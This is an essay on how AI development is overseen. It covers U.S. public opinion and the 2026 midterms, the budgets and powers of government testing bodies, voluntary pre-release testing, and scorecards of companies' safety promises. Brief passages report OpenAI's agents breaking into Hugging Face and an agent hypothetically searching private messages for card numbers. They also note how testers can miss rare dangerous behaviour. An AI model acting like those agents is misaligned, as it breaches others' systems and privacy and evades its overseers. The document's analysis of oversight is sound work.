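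Reminding people of competition with China also changes their answers. America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33%. Such a large shift after a single argument suggests that many people hold their opinions weakly. Yet 50% still preferred limits after hearing this argument, which the industry often uses against them.

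Polls by advocates need extra care because the sponsor chooses the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development, and that just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The first result resembles those of independent pollsters. The second seems to conflict with CBS News' finding that very few people want to stop AI completely, although a pause "until safety is proven" sounds temporary, unlike a complete stop. A politician who relied on the institute's poll could overestimate public support for an actual pause, particularly one that lasted for years.

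People agree much less about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 80% of whom favoured a careful approach. For oversight, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About a tenth wanted no regulation.

The industry's narrow win in the Fox poll is odd, because in both of Pew's surveys, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The voters who chose the industry may just have preferred engineers to politicians. Nobody chose independent experts or a specialist regulator, apparently because Fox didn't offer them. In Gallup's poll, 72% of adults said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies.

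### What the public knows

Pollsters usually measure knowledge of AI by asking people how much they think they know. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI and 35% a good amount, while 34% said just some and 17% hardly anything. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% of the 3,152 adults surveyed in June 2026 called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable, up from 60% a year earlier. We can't treat the difference between the two pollsters' results as growth in knowledge, because "somewhat knowledgeable" is an easier description to accept than "a good amount".

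Self-ratings also don't test what people know. People may feel more knowledgeable because they use AI more. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. But people can use a chatbot every day without learning how developers test it for safety. Measuring the public's readiness to oversee developers would require factual questions, such as whether a company needs the government's permission to release a new model, or whether it may use a dangerous model internally without telling anyone.

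Surveys suggest indirectly that the public knows it has a lot to learn. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 33% of the public were unsure whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, compared with 9% of experts. Smeltz and El Baz, in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, describe Americans in June 2025 as still forming their views. Only a plurality in their survey preferred greater regulation, which is much weaker support than in polls that ask people to choose between caution and mistakes.

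Voters can support oversight without an inspector's expertise if they care enough to object when politicians tell inspectors to drop a case. But voters who know almost nothing about AI can't easily tell a strong law from a weak one. If Congress passed an "AI Safety Act" that let developers write their own tests, many people might think it had given them what they wanted.

A deliberative poll is a good way to find out whether ordinary people can judge such questions. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefings, let them question experts and discuss the subject with each other, and then survey them again. The China experiment is a very crude version, since people heard a single argument and no reply. It shows that new information can change opinions about AI, but not that people reach better opinions when they have time to learn.

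### What lawmakers know

Members of Congress are harder to survey than the public. For *Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), Carvão, Ancheva and three other Harvard researchers interviewed some members, along with congressional staff and tech industry leaders, and analysed 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress (2023–2024). Carvão is a former IBM executive, and Ancheva worked for one of the European Parliament's leading negotiators on the AI Act. The researchers see emerging areas of agreement between policymakers and the industry, and opportunities for a unified national approach. They propose that government and industry set standards together and that a private market of auditors check whether companies meet them.

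This is better evidence of what lawmakers want than of what they know. Members who agree to an interview about AI are probably more interested in it than colleagues who decline. The bills are also limited evidence of knowledge, because a member can introduce a bill that somebody else drafted. Lawmakers who agree with industry may have understood the subject and found that the companies had a point, or they may have relied on the companies to explain it to them, which is how Dickinson thinks capture begins. To find out which, researchers would have to ask lawmakers to explain the proposals they support and the best objections to them.

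Wiblin thinks the lawmakers who discuss AI today know more than those who would join after a disaster. He names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, as leaders in the push to act. If he is right, Congress has a few interested members and many who have not yet needed to learn the subject. Members can also rely on staff who know it, if Congress hires such people.

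### How much voters cared in November 2026

Democrats won the midterms easily. By Wiblin's count, they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He suggests AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the vote against the Republicans.

The exit polls neither confirm nor rule out that ranking. According to CBS News (2026), voters who had to pick their most important issue from a list chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. Republican voters put immigration second. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same about the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a lower figure, just over half, for AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Voters could name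 as many major factors as they liked, so the economy, democracy, corruption and immigration could all rank above AI.

Some candidates did think AI could win votes. Sherrod Brown, running for the Senate in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, running for governor of Texas, made data centers central to their campaigns, and both won. But other issues could explain why Democrats did well. Trump's approval rating was 38% in the early exit polls, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100,000 voters in which most said inflation had caused their families at least moderate hardship.

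The size of the victories also makes it hard to attribute them to any minor issue. In a race that ends 51% to 49%, an issue decides the result if it makes slightly more than one voter in a hundred switch sides. Wiblin says Democrats won Texas by 11 points, and reversing that margin would have required nearly six voters in a hundred to switch. AI might have helped Hinojosa without deciding the result.

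How Republicans voted is the best evidence that AI rarely decided anyone's vote. Most self-identified Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so most evidently cared more about something else. The people most worried about AI also cast a small share of the votes. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, but WHYY reports that only about a tenth of midterm voters were under 30.

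People can vote against data centers without supporting oversight of AI developers. CBS News found earlier in the year that people disliked the idea of a local data center because of its effects on the environment and resources. A farmer worried about his water supply may have no opinion about whether OpenAI tests its models properly. But in the exit polls, voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data center nearby, so at least some of the opposition may be about AI itself.

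Local ballot measures pose the same difficulty. Opponents of data centers point out that voters approved the great majority of proposals to restrict them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) replies that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Cato opposes most AI regulation, but it is right that 21 local votes in one state are a poor guide to national opinion.

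### Unready or unheard

The rival view is that the public is paying attention but cannot make politicians listen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on the gap between elite and popular opinion when he read the AI Policy Institute's poll in 2023. *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, makes the same case. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

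Voters can't easily express their view by changing parties. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Yet Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes. If every Democrat in Wiblin's count voted to override him, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

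The data center measures give this view some support. When people could vote directly on something related to AI, they usually voted to restrict it. But their power was over land use, so a town that refuses a data center still has no say over what a developer trains elsewhere.

Still, a lack of channels is only part of the explanation. Voters who care strongly about an issue can force parties to compete over it, as they do over immigration. If Republicans who distrust AI had been willing to leave their party over it, Republican candidates would have had a strong reason to change their position. Voters don't yet trust either party much on AI, possibly because neither has needed that trust to keep its voters.

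The public response to AI is certainly no longer the "crickets" that Gooen described in 2021. SSRS (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The polls and the midterms suggest that a politician who proposes stricter oversight can expect broad approval, but one who does nothing probably won't lose an election because of it. The attention condition is therefore only partly met.

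Public attention could also change quickly. Wiblin says that the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did the most to build support for action in Congress. Yet the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was about the same in September as in February, so the events may have made people care more about an opinion they already held. Wiblin expects a worse incident to bring in many more voters and lawmakers, most of whom will know little about AI, and he thinks they will rally around a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence". They would then have to decide quickly what counts as superintelligence and who should check that nobody is building it.

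## What government bodies have the staff, money and access to check

If voters pushed governments to check AI developers, CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office would be the first to do the work. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts UK AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing the newest models.

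| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | "Tiny" division (Associated Press) | More than 100 | Commission employees |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and corrections, and impose sanctions |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Can use its legal powers to evaluate models |
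| What it publishes | Assessments of models until July 2026, and guidance | Test findings and a report on trends across more than 30 systems | A code of practice for general-purpose models |

If CAISI spent as much per technical employee as its British counterpart, $10 million would pay for about a dozen technical staff, including their offices and computing power. This estimate is rough because the two bodies may spend their money differently. If it is close, CAISI has two or three technical staff for each of the five developers that have agreed to let it test their models.

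It is too early to judge how well the AI Office uses its new powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) cites the office's code of practice as an example of turning general promises into verifiable safety requirements.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April, CAISI got a new director who lost the job within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

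The centre was still doing competent work when Fall left. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report released on 17 July, covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anybody can download. The evaluators judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. According to NIST, they also found it potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models of its kind, though people who run it on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The evaluators finished 22 days after the model came out.

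The evaluators didn't need anyone's permission to test a model that is free to download. The other 2026 model assessment in NIST's news list also covers a downloadable Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reports help Americans understand a foreign rival, but they do little to hold American developers accountable for their own models.

In August members of Congress started asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. When the Associated Press later sent the White House specific questions about the centre, it got no answers. NIST does list new guidance from the centre, so developers can still get its advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing, but the public can't see how their models did in its tests.

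The centre then changed its name for the second time in 18 months. According to Stanciuc, the 2025 change moved the emphasis away from safety. The 2026 change seems only to follow Trump's new name for AI.

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

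Both could be right. Bovens observed that inspectors with few powers of their own rely on the authority of the minister above them, and no American official has more authority than the president. A centre that speaks for him might get quicker answers from developers, but it would also find it harder to publish something that embarrasses him or a company he favours. A new public assessment of an American model, especially an unflattering one, would be a good sign of the centre's independence.

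OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose models the centre tests. It may want a credible outsider to vouch for its models. The centre cannot punish OpenAI, so the company may also prefer a well-funded centre to a regulator with that power.

### How voluntary testing works

Under voluntary agreements, developers let government staff test models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements also cover research and assessments after release, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026).

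A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up another route, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking.

A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The developer may then release the model to everybody. The order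 gives officials no veto and states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval.

The 30 days look like a political compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. CAISSI's 22 days on GLM-5.2 suggest a month is enough for a useful report, at least on a model that the evaluators can run freely. A month is probably too short to test a new kind of model, find a serious fault, wait for the developer to fix it and test again.

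Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the order is voluntary in form but builds substantial institutions, such as the NSA's tests and the review period. A later president or Congress could make these compulsory much faster than they could create them from scratch. The order also creates something close to a standard, because the NSA has to decide how capable a model must be before it needs special handling. But the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to every company. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

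The NSA tests only cyber capabilities, while CAISI has a broader remit. Hatheway wants independent researchers to test for a wider range of public concerns, including privacy and the reliability of information.

### What testers miss when the company controls access

A tester who relies on a company's voluntary cooperation sees only what the company chooses to show. The company may withhold a model or submit an early version that behaves differently from the one it sells. The order's 30 days are also counted back from a model's release, so a developer could use the model internally for months before officials see it.

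Even a tester with the right model may get too little information about what it did. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps. Older tests would check only whether the agent booked the right flight. But it could have searched the customer's private messages for a credit card number, and a tester would have to read the record of every step to notice. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

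After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the private research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the attack. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said that the two organisations worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). He added that outsiders still don't know how far the hack reached into OpenAI's own systems. Like the private evaluators, the government testers at CAISI and UK AISI have no legal right to a company's files, so they could also have to work with incomplete files.

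### The cost of a convincing test

The credits mattered because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. Frazier worries about a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to expensive chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. (Tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes, and companies usually charge by the token.) Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academic researchers rely on partnerships with companies to get access, which influences the questions they ask.

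Rare faults are expensive to rule out because doing so takes many test runs. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in a fraction *q* of its runs. The chance that a tester sees nothing wrong in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the agent does something dangerous in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. If customers run it a million times, there could still be about 3,000 dangerous incidents.

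To show that the agent misbehaves less than once in 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 300,000 runs without misbehavior. At a hypothetical $10 a run, one kind of test on one agent would cost $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's annual budget but only about 4% of UK AISI's.

The calculation assumes that testers try situations at random. Skilled testers can find a fault in far fewer runs because they look for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. Expertise can therefore make up for some missing computing power, as Bovens's point about ombudsmen would suggest, but only when there is a fault to find. Testers who find nothing still have to show that they searched thoroughly.

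### Britain's counter-example

People with the necessary skills usually work for AI companies. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match. Congress cannot match the salaries and shares that Google or Nvidia can offer either, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

UK AISI shows that a government can hire such people anyway. Transformer reports that the British government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay. Many of the staff still took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's columnist. They came from universities, AI safety organisations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain has built up this expertise in the roughly three years since the institute was founded.

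The staff also get access to important models. UK AISI had early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first restricted because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, based on its research on more than 30 systems. Its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, but the institute has published findings on Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The claim that no government could understand what a developer showed it is therefore much too strong.

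The British model has other weaknesses besides its reliance on voluntary cooperation. Staff hired from the companies bring expertise, but they could also bring the companies' assumptions, and some may hope to return to a better-paid job there. There is little sign so far that this has made them side with their former employers. The columnist writes that staff privately worry about the safety of new systems, and that many want the government to intervene more. But the column argues for giving the institute a bigger role, and readers cannot check what anonymous officials say in private.

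Britain's success would also be hard for many countries to copy at once. If ten governments each wanted 100 specialists of this quality, they would compete with each other as well as with AI companies. Small countries may do better to share test results than to set up their own institutes.

### Congress without its technical advisers

Legislators need to know enough about AI to write sensible laws and question companies at hearings, though they don't need to test models themselves. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff helped legislators understand technology. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, ranging from quick answers to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of Republican leader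 Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government.

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny part of federal spending. But Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, points out that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

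By comparison, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. The total of $48.5 million is more than the old office would cost in today's money and nearly five times CAISI's budget. Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the total overstates spending on AI lobbying. Still, a few companies can easily afford to explain technology to Congress, while Congress has chosen not to pay for independent advice on the same scale.

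Part of the old office's work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Congressional staff also learn about AI from fellowships and briefings. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technical experts in Congress, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the foundation, says staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Companies that sponsor briefings are willing to suggest policies to these staff.

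Some critics complain that the fellowships often have links to the tech industry. Kosar thinks the privately funded ones are good on the whole, particularly if the fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. When a fellow leaves after a year, Congress loses what that person knows, such as what a company promised at the last hearing.

Germany kept its parliament's technology office, and it was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The study's speed is evidence that parliaments don't have to learn about AI too late, though it doesn't prove that German legislators made better decisions.

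### Ordinary regulators in Britain

The British government wants existing regulators to deal with AI, the approach Dickinson favours for the United States. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three of them whether they had the resources, expertise and powers to do it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none specialises in it.

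Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said money was the greatest obstacle. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounts to a 35% cut. UK AISI gets almost four times as much but has no enforcement powers, while the commission can act against an employer whose AI system discriminates.

The regulators told the committee that equality law already covers most discrimination by AI, so they mainly lack the capacity to enforce it. As a result, they tend to act after harm has happened. A regulator that loses a third of its real income would probably struggle with any new technology, though agencies asking for more money have an obvious interest in blaming their budgets.

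Even with more money, the commission, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom could act on how somebody uses an AI system but could not approve or refuse a new AI product before its launch. Existing regulators could therefore be enough to deal with a biased hiring tool but have no say over a dangerous model. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. The regulators preferred a body to coordinate them, arguing that AI has so many uses that the agencies for each sector understand its effects best. That argument is strong for the uses of AI but much weaker for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

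### Measuring readiness across 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the broadest attempt to measure how ready governments are. Their November 2026 assessment, for the World Internet Conference, covers 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. They divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 narrower indicators. For each indicator, they used public documents to answer a set of yes-or-no questions (130 in total) and placed the country in one of five tiers. They treat the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

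| Dimension | Share of ratings in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Countries did best at setting up institutions and worst at deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Two-thirds of them reached the top tiers for writing and updating technical standards, but only a quarter did so for reporting incidents and near misses. Writing standards is cheaper than running tests, and companies rarely object to it.

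An advantage of the method is that anyone can see how a country earns its tier. To reach the second-highest tier for resources, for example, a country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and at least one supporting measure, such as a dedicated budget or training for civil servants. Seven of the 24 countries met these requirements.

But the questions cover only whether something exists, not its scale. A dedicated budget of $10 million gets the same "yes" as one of £66 million. The indicator for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, also counts results that companies publish about their own models. A country could apparently reach the second-highest tier because its developers test their own models, even if its government tests none. By contrast, the NSA's classified tests would get no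 credit unless officials published something about them. The researchers accept that an arrangement can exist without a published document.

The writing group's members come from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, four of the companies that a Chinese overseer would have to check. Zeng also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. The group charts each country's results on the 22 indicators but doesn't combine them into overall scores or a ranking.

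### Whether findings change decisions

Budgets and headcounts measure what goes into oversight. In the inspection model, more money and staff raise the chance that somebody inspects an AI system and notices a fault. But budgets and headcounts don't measure how the developer responds. A government could double its testing staff and find twice as many faults without delaying any releases.

One indicator in the assessment, on controlling how companies deploy AI, comes closer to measuring results. To reach its top two tiers, a country needs a case since 2024 in which an authority began to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system. Only five of the 24 countries reached those tiers. Their cases may have little to do with dangerous frontier models, because the indicator also includes decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities.

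Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, but that doesn't show that government testers' findings can force a withdrawal. To judge whether testers make a difference, outsiders would need to know what the testers told a developer before a release and what the developer changed as a result. Non-disclosure agreements and classified tests keep most of this information private. After each release, officials could publish a summary of the serious faults they reported and whether the developer fixed them, without explaining how to exploit them.

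The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which the US road safety agency crash-tests, publishing the results and setting standards that carmakers have to meet. CAISSI has no such standards to enforce, and its future role is unclear now that developers have promised in the White House Accord to work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testing still has a purpose partly because CAISSI works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which know things about weapons that no company should be able to share with a private auditor.

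## How far companies keep their voluntary safety promises

The companies' promise to work with independent auditors is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. AI companies have been making such commitments since at least 2023. To check whether a company has kept one, researchers break the promise into a list of actions and look for public evidence that the company took each of them.

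For example, Amazon promised the White House in 2023 that it would "red-team" its models, meaning test them by attacking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split this promise into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do too, and whether the attacks cover every danger the promise lists, from help with biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself.

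Amazon got one point out of three, for describing how its own staff attack its models. The researchers found no evidence that outsiders did so, or that anybody tested whether the models could copy themselves. A more generous scorer could have given Amazon a second point for external testing, because the researchers note elsewhere that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but didn't publish the findings.

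Scorers often disagree like this. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions in the study and gave the same answer to 363 of them, or 76%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers settled their differences by discussion and blame much of the disagreement on vague promises such as "protecting children". The promises don't provide much of a standard if competent reviewers with the same documents disagree on a quarter of the questions.

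A zero can also mean that a company kept its promise but published no evidence of it. Seven of the eight White House commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company's score is the share of its promises that it both keeps and publicly documents. A company that keeps 80% of its promises and documents two-thirds of those would score 53%, the same as a company that keeps only 53% but documents them all.

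### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had only about five months to act on its promises.

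Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average for this promise was 23% in the paper's detailed results and 17% in its summary, and either figure puts it last. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that has all three security points in the detailed results but apparently had none when the summary was written.

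That score is hard to interpret, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. The researchers accept this, but note that for each security point, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them don't make models that produce either, so they got most or all of their points for this commitment automatically. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. The researchers gave credit for a good step even when the company did something elsewhere that contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

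Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The study can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. The researchers suspect that the first seven already worked in line with the commitments. If so, their higher scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

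### Scoring transparency

It takes repeated studies to show whether companies are getting better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a regular scorecard. It scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the data and computing power behind their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, so both projects rely on some of the same judgements about what counts as evidence.

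The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in scores overstates how much more secretive the industry became, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions in 2025 and added some secretive companies, including xAI. But several companies that they had also scored in 2024 lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder questions may explain the small losses. The clearest evidence of a retreat is when a company stops publishing something it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

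Public scores can persuade companies to publish more. For the index's 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and each company disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. But the effect seems limited. In 2025, the five biggest American developers in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for an excellent one.

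The index partly measures companies' willingness to prepare reports, since those that prepared their own scored considerably higher. It also doesn't measure safety, because a company could get full marks by disclosing everything about a dangerous model. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders know a lot about how it builds its models.

### Grading safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade safety itself. The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, and the institute averages the grades. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The table compares its grades with those of the previous edition, from December 2025, and shows whether each company signed the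 safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Signed at Seoul | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes (as Google) | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes (as Zhipu) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No | No |
| xAI | D | F | Yes | Yes |
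| DeepSeek | D | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Yes | No |

Small changes in these grades don't mean much. The institute added two indicators between the editions, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. The report also gives OpenAI two different grades for the same average of 2.28, a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text.

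In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral complained that the index's method penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for indicators that reward a developer for controlling how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. The maker of an open model can still publish which dangers it tests for before release. After the index's December edition, OpenAI and Google described their safety work to The Independent without disputing particular grades.

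Axios also notes that several panel members, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, are known for their worries about advanced AI. Yi Zeng, who co-led the assessment of 24 countries' readiness, is also on the panel. Two of the indicators are hard to defend as measures of safety: whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Outsiders can't tell how much they affected the grades, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

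The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish this information. Wang and colleagues had the same problem.

The facts in the index are more useful than the grades. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external tests relate to internal deployment. The experts also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and none had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm.

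### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which some laws now require. Comparing the signatories with the institute's findings gives a rough idea of how many kept this promise. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed, and five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai had not. The index doesn't cover the other nine signatories, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung.

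It is much easier to check that a company has a safety framework than to judge whether the framework would restrain it. xAI has technically kept its promise, but the experts called its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company has a defined duty to act when a model crosses one. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisory group. Most companies also describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so outsiders can't tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards.

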